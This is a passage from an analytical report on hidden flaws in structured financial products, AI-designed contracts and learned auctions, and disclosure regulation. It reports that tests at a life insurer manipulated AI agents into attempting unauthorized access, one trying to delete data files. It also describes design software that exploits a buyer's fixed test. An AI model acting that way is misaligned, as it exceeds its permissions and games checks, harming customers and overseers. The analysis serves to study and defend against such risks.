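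Losses also varied for reasons that researchers cannot fully explain. Cordell and colleagues built a statistical model to predict each CDO's losses from its size, assets, structure and year of issue, and it explained 57% to 59% of the variation. CDOs with more assets lost significantly more, which they interpreted as a cost of complexity. A trap could explain some of the remaining variation, but so could differences between individual mortgage bonds that their broad categories missed.

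The main reason to doubt that banks used the trap is that they had easier methods. They could repeat false figures about the loans, or leave out the name of the person who chose the bonds. If the rating agencies were not looking for clusters, a bank that wanted to concentrate bad bonds had no need to hide the cluster.

The CDOs were also small by the standards of the tampering model, holding 137 assets on average, compared with 10,000 in the earlier example. With a safety margin of three standard deviations, about 70 of the 137 assets would have to be lemons to make a product almost certain to fail. The whole market had 727 of these CDOs, and each bank sold only some of them, while the theorems describe portfolios that grow without limit.

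The banks' own losses point the same way. A seller who plants a trap profits by keeping the junior tranches or by betting against the product. Cordell and colleagues tested whether the banks most active in betting against mortgages had sold the worst CDOs. The four worst performers, after adjusting for the type of deal, were Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Bear Stearns and UBS, which had often kept the most senior tranches of their own CDOs. Citigroup alone wrote down $34.1 billion and UBS $21.8 billion. These banks seem to have misjudged their products. (Knowing which bank had sold a CDO also improved the statistical model only slightly, by a little over one percentage point.)

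One trader at a bank can know that the bonds are bad while another buys them, and the figures for the whole bank do not show what each desk knew. Paulson's profit on Abacus would not appear in Goldman's results.

Historical data can hardly settle whether these products contained traps. A trap becomes visible after the fact when one group of products fails while similar ones survive. But CDOs issued in 2007 lost 84% on average, and most tranches below AAA lost everything. With failures this widespread, products with traps would not stand out from the rest.

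A direct search for clusters would face other difficulties, even though the database that Cordell and colleagues used contains most of the asset lists needed and a computer could compare all 264,000 pairs of the 727 CDOs in seconds. A high overlap would prove little, because banks that bought whatever bonds were on sale at the time would also have created clusters. Managers could replace the assets in many CDOs for up to five years, and the database doesn't always show what a CDO held on the day it closed. A search that found nothing would also not rule out a well-hidden trap.

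Emails would be better evidence than asset lists. The SEC reconstructed the Abacus selection from messages and records of meetings between the firms. Someone who deliberately spread lemons over hundreds of products would probably have left spreadsheets or code, while an accidental trap would have left no such record.

### Complexity and investors' returns

Complicated products may have served investors badly even if nobody deliberately built hidden flaws into them. Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2019), in *Complexity in Structured Finance*, measured the complexity of pre-crisis mortgage deals from their documents, using counts such as prospectus pages and tranches. Securities from more complex deals defaulted more often and earned lower returns. A one-standard-deviation increase in complexity was associated with an 18% increase in defaults on AAA securities. More complex deals did not offer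 higher yields, which suggests that buyers did not recognise the extra risk.

One explanation is that issuers used complexity to hide bad loans. Another is that they tailored the deals to different buyers. A pension fund may want payments in twenty years and a money manager in two, so a deal that suits both needs more tranches and longer documents. Tailoring would explain why investors accepted ordinary yields on complex deals, but not why the AAA securities in those deals defaulted more. Poor loans may also have needed more elaborate protection, in which case they caused the complexity. These measures of complexity also have little to do with computational hardness. A computer can easily process a 500-page prospectus, but the factoring derivative is computationally hard even though it fits on one page.

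Products sold to households give cleaner evidence, because researchers can often calculate what they were worth. Henderson and Pearson (2011), in *The dark side of financial innovation*, studied 64 issues of SPARQS, a product that Morgan Stanley sold to retail investors. SPARQS paid regular interest and repaid investors in shares of a particular company, unless the bank bought the product back early at a set price. The bank would do this when the shares had risen, so investors bore most of the losses but gave up much of the gain.

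Henderson and Pearson priced these terms with standard option models. On average, investors paid almost 8% more than the products were worth, so someone who paid $1,000 got a product worth about $926. The average expected return was slightly below zero. Henderson and Pearson found no tax advantage or other benefit that would make up for this.

In *Catering to Investors Through Security Design*, Célérier and Vallée (2017) studied a much larger market. They analysed the written payoff formulas of about 55,000 retail products sold in Europe between 2002 and 2010, and measured complexity by counting features such as caps, barriers and conversion into shares. They also recorded each product's headline rate, the return it would pay in the best case. Headline rates exceeded market interest rates by more when market rates were low. Products with higher headline rates were more complex and more profitable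 for the banks.

In an invented example, a bank offers 7% a year on an investment when deposits pay 2%, but repays less than the original amount if any one of three shares falls by half. The 7% is easy to understand and makes a good advertisement. To judge the risk, the buyer has to estimate how likely it is that at least one of the three shares will fall that far. A bank can estimate this in seconds with a simulation, but most households can't.

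Some buyers make poor choices even when comparing the products takes almost no calculation. Egan (2019), in *Brokers versus Retail Investors*, studied reverse convertibles, which are bonds that pay high interest but may repay the investor in shares if the share price falls. Investors often bought one when an otherwise identical bond with better terms was available. Brokers' fees averaged 1.12 percentage points higher on the inferior bonds. Egan estimated that aligning brokers' incentives with their clients' would raise investors' risk-adjusted returns by more than one percentage point.

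Despite these findings, some complicated products may benefit their buyers. Calvet, Célérier and colleagues (2023), in *Can Security Design Foster Household Risk-Taking?*, examined products in Sweden that promised to return most or all of the investor's money, plus a share of any rise in the stock market. Households that bought them increased the expected return on their savings, especially those that had been least willing to take risks. Someone who would otherwise have kept everything in a bank account may gain from such a product even after paying the bank's mark-up.

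It was feasible to analyze the contracts in all of these retail markets, but the buyers lacked a pricing model or a broker with a reason to show them the alternatives. A seller with better software than its customers could therefore overcharge them with contracts that a regulator could easily price.

### Private credit and the financing of AI

Two bankruptcies in September 2025 showed that basic facts about collateral can still go unchecked. Both involved private credit, meaning loans that are made by investment funds and other lenders and are not traded on public markets. Tricolor, a Texas company, sold used cars to people with poor credit and borrowed against their car loans. Federal prosecutors alleged in December 2025 that its executives had pledged the same loans to more than one lender and altered records to make bad loans look acceptable. The prosecutors said that by August 2025 Tricolor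 had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral but had only about $1.4 billion.

First Brands, a maker of car parts, entered bankruptcy with more than $10 billion of liabilities. It had raised money by selling finance companies the invoices its customers had not yet paid. The company's advisers began to investigate whether it had sold some invoices more than once. One creditor said that as much as $2.3 billion had "simply vanished".

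A laptop can find the duplicates in a list of a million loan or invoice numbers in about a second. Each lender has only its own list, though, so a lender that checks every loan pledged to it will still miss a duplicate pledged to another lender. Altered records are harder to catch, but a lender can compare a sample of them with bank statements or phone the borrowers. Neither kind of alleged fraud required a pattern like the planted dense subgraph.

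Borrowing for AI data centres has raised concerns about opacity on a larger scale. The Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in its Financial Stability Report. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank warned that the way companies finance AI makes stress in one area more likely to spread.

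One example of circular financing is a chipmaker investing in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The investment shows up as revenue for the chipmaker, and a lender may count the same money as evidence that both companies are doing well. If the AI company runs into trouble, the chipmaker loses a customer and the value of its stake at the same time. A lender could work this out from a full list of debts and ownership stakes, but much of that information is private.

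The Bank is warning about missing information and shared risks, not alleging that anyone is hiding bad assets. Better records would help lenders see these shared risks. But if many of the same firms also held naked credit default swaps on one another, even a regulator with complete records might be unable to work out which firms could still pay after a large default.

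## AI systems as designers of contracts

A program can design a contract if it has an objective, a range of possible terms, a model of how the other side will respond, and a way of searching through the terms. The objective might be the seller's expected profit, and the terms might be thresholds, dates and lists of assets. The model predicts what each version will pay and whether a buyer will accept it. The search then keeps the most profitable version that the model predicts a buyer will accept.

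### Passing a fixed test

Suppose a bank sells notes for $1,000 each. A note repays $1,000 after a year unless a condition in the contract cuts the repayment. (The example ignores interest.) The bank's software can set the cut at 10%, 25% or 50%. The cut can apply if share prices fall by at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 30%, or if interest rates rise by at least 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 percentage points. It can also apply if either event happens, or only if both do. These options allow 120 possible notes.

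The buyer tests each note on eight scenarios. In four of them, shares fall by one of the listed amounts and rates stay the same. In the other four, rates rise and shares stay the same. The buyer pays the full $1,000 for any note that repays in full in all eight.

Suppose shares have a 30% chance of falling at least 5% and an 8% chance of falling at least 20%. Rates have the same chances of rising at least 0.5 and 2 points, and the two are independent. With a 50% cut, some of the possible notes look like this:

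| When the cut applies | Passes the test? | Chance of a cut | Seller's average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares fall 5% or rates rise 0.5 points | No | 51% | $255 |
| Shares fall 5% | No | 30% | $150 |
| Shares fall 5% and rates rise 0.5 points | Yes | 9% | $45 |
| Shares fall 20% and rates rise 2 points | Yes | 0.64% | $3.20 |

Only the 48 notes that require both events pass the test, and the software picks the one with the $45 margin. Nobody has told it to deceive the buyer, but every note that passes sells for the same price, so the software can raise the margin only by lowering payments in scenarios the test leaves out.

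The buyer could add scenarios in which shares and rates both move, but the software could then choose a rule that also requires a third event. If there are 100 such factors, and each can stay the same or change in one of four ways, there are 79,200 scenarios in which exactly two factors change, about 10 million in which three do, and about 8 × 10^69 in total.

A buyer who read this note would notice the condition immediately. It would be much harder to spot if the payments came from a formula with hundreds of terms, or from a neural network, which has no written clauses.

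The rating agencies' simulations before 2008 were also a fixed test, since they used only a few standard models of default, as *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* notes. A bank with the same software could have searched for products that did well in those simulations but badly outside them.

### Who knows about the flaw

A seller may ask an AI system for a hidden flaw. A bank could tell the system to plant a cluster of bad loans in its portfolio, run every known detection test on the result, and try again until the portfolio passed. A team of mathematicians could do this without AI, but the bank would have to hire them and trust them to keep quiet. The bank's instructions might still survive in the AI system's logs, just as the emails about Abacus survived.

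Optimization can also produce a flaw that nobody asked for, as in the example of the notes. The software has already simulated the scenarios, so the seller could find the flaw by checking which ones produce the margin. But a seller who is making money may not be curious enough to check.

Sometimes even the seller doesn't know about the flaw, as with the accidental clusters that Arora and colleagues warned about. Suppose software has to place 40 million loans in 4,000 products, with limits on the regions, credit scores and loan sizes in each. It may meet the limits by repeatedly putting the same kinds of loan together. A seller who knew which loans were bad could count them in each product within seconds. But if the loans have a fault that nobody has discovered, the seller has to search for clusters just as the buyer does.

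Software that learns from past profits could make such clusters more common. If portfolios with clusters earned the bank more, the software would increasingly choose the groupings that created them, even if nobody at the bank understood why they were profitable.

Banks had access to design software well before modern AI. Arora and colleagues cite a 2007 article on designing CDO-squareds by constraint programming, in which a computer searches for an arrangement that satisfies a list of rules. They thought the design criteria in this literature were too weak to deal with planted clusters.

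### Neural networks as auction designers

No one appears to have documented the sale of an AI-designed contract with a computationally hidden defect. This is only weak evidence that such contracts do not exist, because the defect would be hard to find. The closest research evidence comes from auctions, where neural networks have produced rules with flaws that the networks' designers missed in their own tests.

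An auction is truthful if bidders can never gain by lying about what the items are worth to them. Suppose you value a painting at $100 and the only other bidder offers $80. If the winner pays their own bid, bidding $100 gains you nothing, while bidding $81 gains you $19. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, you pay $80 either way and have no reason to lie. Researchers call the gain from the best lie "regret", so your regret is $19 in the first auction and zero in the second.

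The economist Roger Myerson worked out in 1981 how to maximize revenue from a truthful auction of one item. Doing this for several items is much harder. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, January 2026) noted that the exact best auction was still unknown even for two items and two bidders.

RegretNet, which Dütting and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses neural networks to look for good approximations to optimal auctions. As *ProportionNet* (2020) explains, an auction's rules are functions that turn bids into allocations and payments, and neural networks can approximate functions. One network determines who gets each item and another sets what they pay. Training on a large sample of possible valuations adjusts the networks to raise revenue, with a penalty for regret.

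To calculate the penalty, the program must find each bidder's best lie. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022), which introduced a successor to RegretNet called RegretFormer, describes the usual method. The program starts with a false bid and changes it in small steps that each increase the bidder's profit. It may stop at a lie that no small change can improve, even though a very different lie would earn much more. RegretNet's auctions are therefore only approximately truthful and come with no guarantee, as *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) points out.

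Checking every lie is infeasible for large auctions. With 1,000 possible bids for each of ten items, a single bidder has 10^30 possible lies.

You et al. tested how much the usual method misses. They measured the regret of three auction designs for three bidders and ten items, testing each design with the search settings used by the creators of all three. RegretNet's search starts from 1,000 random lies and improves each one 2,000 times. RegretFormer's starts from one lie and improves it 1,000 times, while ALGnet's starts from 300 lies and improves each one 300 times in much smaller steps.

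| Auction design | Regret with RegretNet's settings | With ALGnet's settings | With RegretFormer's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0004 | 0.0016 |
| ALGnet | 0.0048 | 0.0016 | 0.0039 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0106 | 0.1440 | 0.0052 |

RegretFormer's measured regret was 28 times as high with ALGnet's test settings as with its own. But ALGnet's settings produced the lowest measured regret for the other two designs, so a buyer could not have relied on any one of these tests. In these experiments an item is usually worth between 0 and 1 to each bidder, so ten items are worth about 5 on average. RegretFormer's regret of 0.144 with ALGnet's settings is about 3% of that, which is small but well above the near-zero figure from its own test.

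Longer searches find more regret, but they take a lot of computation. For an ALGnet auction with five bidders, a three-hour search found a regret of 0.00015, while a 217-hour search found 0.00524, about 35 times as much.

You et al. also propose a check that needs less computation, which changes the bid on one item at a time. For ten items with 1,000 possible bids each, this means trying 10,000 lies per bidder. The largest gain it finds is a lower bound on the true regret, so a reported figure below that bound must be wrong. Like the note buyer's test, this check misses gains that appear only when several things change at once, so You et al. use the best one-item lies as starting points for a wider search.

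These experiments don't show whether training pushed RegretFormer towards flaws that its own test would miss, or whether the test was too weak to find ordinary flaws. Either way, the auctioneer can also be harmed, because the auction may raise less money than its designer predicted if bidders discover profitable lies.

Some learned auctions pass stricter tests. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020) adapted neural network verification methods to RegretNet. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (October 2026) reported that all its RegretNet auctions passed a full check for truthfulness. These auctions also beat Myerson's auction and the second-price auction on 8 of 12 deliberately difficult sets of valuations. But the paper suggested that RegretNet might need much more training for three or more bidders.

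### Learned contracts and AI negotiators

Other researchers have trained AI systems to design contracts between a principal, who wants some work done, and an agent, who does it. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) describes the standard set-up. The principal offers payments that depend on the outcome, and the agent accepts or refuses. An agent who accepts then chooses an action that the principal cannot see.

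Suppose a project is worth $100 if it succeeds. Working hard costs the agent $10 and raises the chance of success from 40% to 80%. If the principal pays a $24 bonus for success, the agent does better by not working hard, and the principal's expected profit is $30.40. With a $26 bonus, the agent does better by working hard, and the principal's expected profit is $59.20.

Jumps like this make the best contract hard to find by gradual adjustment. *Deep Contract Design via Discontinuous Networks* (Wang, Dütting and colleagues, 2023) first applied deep learning to this problem, using a network that can represent such jumps. The network learned the principal's profit from a few examples and found approximately optimal contracts for problems with many actions and outcomes. The jumps also matter when checking a contract, because two contracts with almost identical terms can lead to very different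 behaviour.

A principal can also learn by trial and error. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), a program chose among 21 shares of the proceeds to offer an agent that used language models to solve mathematics problems. After 3,000 rounds, it settled on a share close to the theoretical optimum. The agent had stopped learning by then, so the program was adapting to fixed behavior, as the bank's software adapted to the buyer's fixed test.

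Language models can also negotiate terms with each other. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), AI buyers with a budget negotiated with AI sellers that knew the wholesale price. More capable models earned higher profits as sellers and saved more as buyers. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models bargained over supply contracts in a setting where theory predicts that rational parties will agree within two rounds whenever a deal would benefit both. More capable models achieved more of the possible gains and were better at avoiding contracts that left them worse off than no deal.

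These results suggest that a pension fund with a weak model could lose money to a bank with a strong one even when the contract has no hidden properties. One safeguard is to put some limits outside the model's control. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) tested nine language models as shippers and carriers. It gave each model its exact limits and used separate rules to block any illegal offer.

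### Use in finance and law

Financial firms use AI widely. Adoption has accelerated since 2024, according to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. Banks use AI to assess credit risk, detect fraud and process documents. They are more cautious about using it for core decisions in customer-facing and trading businesses, partly because its outputs can be hard to explain. Large asset managers and trading firms, by contrast, adopted machine learning early to choose portfolios.

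Choosing assets and reviewing documents are only steps in creating a structured product, so AI systems that do them are not necessarily designing whole products. Lawyers have been drafting with AI for several years. In 2023 the law firm Allen & Overy introduced ContractMatrix, a tool that uses a language model to draft and amend contracts.

Supervisors' public warnings have mostly concerned other risks. In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* discussed the risks of banks and insurers using AI more in their core financial decisions, especially the risks from faulty models and data. It argued that firms' own controls and the supervision of individual firms could reduce these risks.

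The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how UK firms treat their customers, said in 2025 that it did not plan to write new rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. A UK parliamentary committee later accused the authorities of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April that the Bank disagreed and was running simulations, including of herding, where many AI systems make the same trades at once. In its response to the committee, the Bank warned that risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms planned to use more advanced AI.

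Cyberattacks became a more prominent concern during 2026. In July, the industry body UK Finance (2026) reported that the Bank thought advances in AI since December had increased the risks to financial stability from cyberattacks and disruption. In September, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the board had given the G20 a similar warning.

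The Financial Stability Board published its final guidance in October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the guidance's 12 voluntary practices, which include testing AI systems regularly and preferring explainable models where appropriate. The guidance also describes tests at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate AI agents into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files.

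Explaining how an AI system works would only partly solve the problem of hidden flaws in contracts. A bank could use a simple, fully documented program to assign loans to products and still be unable to tell whether the resulting portfolio contained a cluster.

### How AI could make contracts easier to understand

AI may make contracts easier to read as well as to write. Software could have checked all 210 pairs of exceptions in J. Crew's loan agreement, and a household could ask an AI model to price a complicated investment before buying it. Much of the harm in the historical record came from facts that nobody checked or calculations that buyers did not do. In those cases, AI's help with reading contracts might benefit buyers more than its help with writing them benefits sellers, depending on how well AI systems check contracts.

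AI could also reduce the need for complicated contracts. If drafting and pricing were cheap enough, each investor in a mortgage deal could have a separate, simple contract instead of one of many tranches. For a farmer who wants to insure a $100,000 harvest against a dry summer, a contract that costs $20,000 to write and price is not worth buying, but one that costs $200 might be.

The benefit is smaller for computationally hard properties. If a buyer has to try every combination of yes-or-no events, a computer a thousand times faster lets them handle only about ten more events, because ten more events multiply the number of combinations by 1,024. A seller can add ten events to a contract with almost no effort. But real contracts may not be that hard to check. In the earlier portfolio with a million asset classes, a laptop could detect a 100-product trap in minutes if the buyer knew how an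 honest seller would have assigned the loans.

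## Disclosure of assets, payment rules and whole portfolios

To run that test, the buyer needs a list of the assets in all 10,000 products, and neither US nor EU law requires a seller to publish one. The disclosure rules that followed the 2008 crisis cover one product at a time and mostly require data on individual loans. US regulators also considered making sellers publish their payment rules as computer programs.

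### Data on every loan

In August 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation AB II, a major revision of its disclosure rules for asset-backed securities (securities paid from a pool of loans or other debts). According to the law firm Chapman and Cutler, issuers must provide standardised data on each asset if the pool contains home loans, commercial mortgages, car loans, car leases or debt securities. National Law Review's *SEC Requests Comment on RMBS and Harmonization of the "Asset-Backed Security" Definition* (2025) reports that issuers must provide up to 270 data points for each home loan. They file the data on EDGAR, the SEC's public database, in a format that software can read. An investor can then count the borrowers with low credit scores instead of relying on a summary in the prospectus.

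Many deals fall outside these rules. Manatt's *SEC Issues Final Regulations on Asset-Backed Securities* lists private placements, which sellers offer only to certain investors, along with synthetic deals and pools whose managers can trade the assets. The SEC had earlier proposed to cover private deals too. Abacus would have been exempt as a synthetic deal, and many of the other mortgage CDOs as managed pools. The rules also leave out student loans, equipment loans and credit cards, according to Skadden's *SEC Adopts Final Regulation AB II Rules* (2014).

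The EU's Securitisation Regulation, which has applied since 2019, covers both public and private deals. Sellers report data on the underlying loans in standard templates. For public deals, which need a prospectus, they send the templates to a securitisation repository, a supervised company that gives investors and regulators access to the data. For private deals, they give the data directly to investors and regulators.

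European institutional investors may buy only deals that meet the EU's reporting rules. In practice this tends to rule out American deals, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2026). A US seller who doesn't want to fill in the EU's reporting templates can still sell to other investors.

Since 2010, the US SEC's Rule 17g-5 has required a seller who hires an agency to rate a structured product to post everything it gives that agency on a password-protected website. Other agencies can access the site if they certify that they will use the information only for ratings. The aim was to let a second agency publish its own rating and expose a lenient one. In principle, such an agency could have caught the oversized AAA tranches that Griffin and Tang found. But nobody pays the second agency for this work, and it may hope that the same seller will hire it next time.

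| Rule | What sellers disclose | Who can see it | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation AB II | Data on each asset | The public | Private, synthetic and managed deals |
| EU Securitisation Regulation | Data on the loans, in templates | Investors and regulators | No repository for private deals |
| Rule 17g-5 | Whatever the hired rating agency received | Other rating agencies | Buyers cannot see it |

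None of these rules requires a seller to link the assets in one product to those in all its others.

### The waterfall as a Python program

To work out who gets paid when some loans default, an investor needs the payment rules, called the waterfall, as well as data on the loans. The waterfall may take up dozens of pages of a prospectus. In 2010 the SEC proposed that issuers also file it as a program in Python, which anyone can use for free. Cadwalader's *At Long Last—SEC Adopts Final Regulation AB II* explains that investors could have combined this program with the loan data and their own assumptions about interest rates, early repayments and defaults.

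The program for the simple CDO of 100 mortgages described earlier would need only a few lines to add up what the borrowers paid and divide the total among the three tranches. Real waterfalls have many more conditions, such as rules that divert cash to senior investors once defaults pass a certain level.

Issuers objected that few people in the industry used Python at the time and that commercial vendors already sold models of most deals. They also worried about who would be liable if the program and the prospectus disagreed. The SEC would have had to decide which version was the contract. Even a small slip can matter. Suppose a prospectus cuts off payments to a tranche after "more than 15" defaults, and the programmer writes "15 or more". With 100 independent loans that each have a 10% chance of default, the chance of a cut-off is 4.0% under the prospectus and 7.3% under the program.

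In 2011 the SEC said it would deal with the waterfall program separately, according to a note on Mondaq. The 2014 rules left it out, though Cadwalader points out that the SEC described the proposal as still open.

The objections look weaker now. Python has become one of the most widely used languages, and if software designs a contract, the seller must already have a program that calculates the payments. Filing that program would cost little and would save each buyer from writing a separate version from the prospectus, with its own mistakes.

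Publishing a contract's payment rules as a program would help most with contracts that are merely tedious to work out, such as the retail products on which banks made large hidden margins. It wouldn't make a computationally hard contract easy to analyze. If a large neural network calculated the payments, for example, the buyer might only be able to run it on more scenarios.

### Effects on loans and on the market

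The best evidence that loan-level reporting changes lenders' behaviour comes from a European Central Bank (ECB) rule. From January 2013, banks that wanted to use asset-backed securities as collateral for loans from the ECB had to report on each underlying loan in a standard format. *Enhancing Loan Quality through Transparency* (Ertan, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2017) compared securitised loans that banks made before and after the change. The later loans were less likely to default, spent less time in arrears and caused smaller losses when they did default.

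Banks may have lent more carefully because outsiders could see how each loan performed. But the euro area was also recovering from a crisis during those years, so a simple before-and-after comparison is hard to interpret. The result also concerns only loan quality, so it doesn't show where sellers put the bad loans. A bank could improve all its loans and still pack the worst into a few products.

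In the United States, no mortgage bond without government backing has been registered with the SEC since Regulation AB II was adopted, according to Dechert's *SEC Solicits Input on RMBS Disclosure and Registration Requirements* (2025). Issuers have instead sold these bonds privately, where the rules do not apply. Critics of the regulation cite this record, and the ABA Banking Journal (2025) carried a statement that it "strongly suggests that the commission's current approach does not work".

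The timing makes this less convincing. Free Writings & Perspectives (2025) reports that every such bond since June 2013 has been sold privately. The SEC adopted the new rules more than a year after that date, so they cannot have driven out issuers who had already left, although the 2010 proposals may have put some of them off. The requirement to report 270 data points on each loan may still be keeping issuers from coming back. Car lenders, who must report far fewer, have kept selling registered securities.

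Another complaint was that investors would receive more data than they could use, as the title of IFLR's *Final Reg AB II creates data overload* suggests. A pool of 5,000 home loans with 270 data points each has 1.35 million entries, which is too many for a person to read but few for a computer, so this complaint is now much weaker. Privacy is a more lasting problem, because someone who knows the date, size and location of a mortgage can often find the borrower in public property records. The SEC responded by making some of the data less precise. For example, issuers give only the first two digits of a property's ZIP code.

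### Why the whole portfolio matters

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* assumes that every buyer sees the whole portfolio, which is far more disclosure than any of these rules require. Even so, if the dense subgraph assumption holds and the portfolio is large enough, no disclosure of the assets will let a real buyer rule out a trap.

But the tests that do find larger traps compare products with one another, so they need the whole list. In the earlier portfolio of 10,000 products, 100 of which are in the trap, a buyer who sees a tenth of the products sees only about a hundredth of the trapped pairs, while the random variation in the four-cycle count falls only to a tenth. So the excess, measured in standard deviations, shrinks in proportion to the share of products the buyer sees, even if the buyer adjusts the count for partial data.

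| Products the buyer can see | Trapped products among them | Excess in standard deviations | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 3.3 | 95% |
| 5,000 | about 50 | 1.6 | 80% |
| 1,000 | about 10 | 0.33 | 57% |
| 100 | about 1 | 0.03 | 51% |

With one product, the buyer has no pairs to compare and can only toss a coin.

Suppose ten pension funds each buy 1,000 of the products, chosen at random. If each fund runs the test on its own products and they combine the results, they will guess correctly about 70% of the time. If they combine their lists of assets before testing, the figure rises to 95%. Nine-tenths of all pairs contain products from two different funds, and no fund can check those pairs alone. A regulator who receives ten complete filings but never merges them is in the same position as funds that test separately.

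Full lists would also help with simpler problems, such as the double pledging alleged at Tricolor, and would let researchers look for unplanned clusters.

### What to file for an AI-designed contract

An auditable filing would start with the contract written as a program and the exact version of any AI model that the payments depend on. If the filing omitted that version, the seller could retrain the model after the sale and change what investors receive. The filing would also need to specify whether the program or the written text governs when the two conflict.

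A list of every product the seller has built from the same assets, including any it kept, would accompany the program. Each entry needs only a product number, an asset number and an asset class, but the numbers and classes have to mean the same thing in every product. If the seller calls a group of loans "class 12" in one product and "class 40" in the next, the buyer can't compare the two products. Someone also has to check the classes against the loans, since a seller could hide a cluster by splitting one class of similar loans into several.

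Regulators do not normally see the objective given to design software, though it may be the most useful part of the filing. For the note in the last section, the objective was to find the note with the highest average margin among those that repaid in full in eight scenarios. A buyer who read this would know to look for losses outside those scenarios. The seller should also disclose any model it used to predict which contracts buyers would accept, because the software can exploit anything the model predicts buyers will miss.

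A log of the search would show which alternatives the software rejected. In the same example, the buyer would see that the software chose a note with an average margin of $45 over one with a margin of $3.20, though the buyer would have paid the same for either. Comparing the two, the buyer would ask where the extra $41.80 came from and find that the source was the chance of shares falling while interest rates rose.

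Logs can be very large. If software tries a million ways of placing 40 million loans in 4,000 products, recording each placement takes about 60 megabytes, and recording all of them takes about 60 terabytes. But if the program always gives the same result from the same starting number, the seller can store only the starting number and score for each attempt. That takes a few dozen megabytes in total, and an auditor can recreate any placement that looks suspicious.

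The log matters less if the software only picks the best of many random placements. In the earlier portfolio of 4,000 products with 1% lemons, about 91 products fail on average if the seller places the lemons at random. Trying a million random placements and keeping the one with the most expected failures would add only about a quarter of one failure, because the lemons spread out almost evenly every time. The danger comes from software that starts with one placement and keeps moving a few loans at a time to earn the seller more.

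A dishonest seller could also fake the log by running the real search in private, then staging a second search with an innocent objective that produces the same contract. To make this harder, a regulator could require the seller to file the program and its objective before the search begins, and could rerun a sample of searches to check that the results match. This would not stop a seller who already knew which contract it wanted and chose the rules of the official search to produce it. But the seller would have to create false records, and investigators could look for records of the real search.

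Even an honest, complete filing might not reveal an accidental flaw. If the software learned from past profits how to group loans, its stated objective may be just "maximise expected profit", and the log may not show why those groupings are profitable. The filing would at least give an outsider the data to investigate.

### Trade secrets and small issuers

A full list of products would show competitors which assets a bank holds and how it structures deals. The objective and the log would reveal more, including how the bank values loans and what it thinks buyers overlook. Traders could use this information to copy the bank's methods or bet against its weakest products. The bank might then spend less on developing better designs, some of which would have benefited buyers.

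Sellers can keep part of this secret and still allow the cluster test, because the test depends only on which products share which classes. A seller can replace "loans made in Fresno to borrowers with low credit scores" with a random code, provided it uses the same code in every product. Buyers could then run the four-cycle count without learning what any class contains. However, someone who can identify the loans in one product from other data can decode the same classes in every other product that contains them.

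The objective and the search log are harder to disguise, so they are better shown only to regulators or to auditors who promise confidentiality. Rule 17g-5 already works in a similar way for rating agencies. Publishing the log a few years later would also protect secrets, but it would not help someone deciding whether to buy. Restricting access also means relying on the people who have it, so a regulator with the only complete list of products must be willing and able to test it.

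The main problem for small issuers is fixed costs. A filing that costs $200,000 to prepare (an invented figure) would add 0.02% to the cost of a $1 billion deal but 0.4% to that of a $50 million one. Some small lenders would stop selling their loans or would sell them to a large bank, which would then have an even larger portfolio in which to hide things.

However, a lender that sells one deal a year has no large portfolio in which to plant this kind of trap. Regulators could exempt it from the portfolio list and the search log but still require the payment program. They would have to count products across a corporate group, or a large bank could qualify for the exemption by splitting its sales among subsidiaries.

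AI design complicates this exemption. Suppose 200 small lenders use the same software, and it tends to put the same kinds of loan together. No single lender has enough products for a cluster to show up, but the 200 together might. In that case, the check should cover the software company's list of all its customers' products.

### Revisions under way in 2025 and 2026

Regulators in the United States and Europe are moving towards lighter disclosure. In September 2025 the SEC asked for comments on whether to change its definition of an asset-backed security and the data it requires on home loans. It said it wanted to give more issuers and investors access to the registered market. The SEC's target for a formal proposal was October 2026, according to CREFC's *Administration Posts Updated Unified Regulatory Agenda*.

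A lighter rule could increase what investors know if it persuaded issuers to register. Investors in a registered deal with 100 data points per loan may learn more than investors in a private deal whose seller decides what to show them. But the rule could reduce what investors know in markets where issuers already register and report more than 100 data points per loan.

The EU Council and Parliament reached a provisional agreement on securitisation on October 21, 2026. It still needs formal approval (EUbusiness, *EU Council and Parliament strike deal to revitalise EU securitisation market*, 2026). Hintze (2026), in *EU Securitization Reform Gains Momentum*, reports that it will probably take effect in the second quarter of 2027 and that lawyers expect it to cut mandatory data fields by at least 35%. In a summary, the European Parliament calls the current templates "too costly and burdensome".

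The European Commission proposed in 2025 that private deals also report to repositories, which would have put far more of each seller's products in one place. The Parliament's draft dropped this requirement, according to Orrick's *EU Securitisation Regulation and Capital Requirements Regulation Reform Proposals* (2025). The draft also kept lighter templates for private deals.

Cutting data fields need not make clusters harder to find, since the test uses only three pieces of information about each asset. Aggregated reporting, where the seller gives totals for groups of assets instead of data on each one, can however make them harder to find. Hintze reports that the EU reforms should allow more aggregated reporting for pools of very many small debts, such as credit card balances. Aggregation is reasonable for estimating average losses, because no single card balance matters much.

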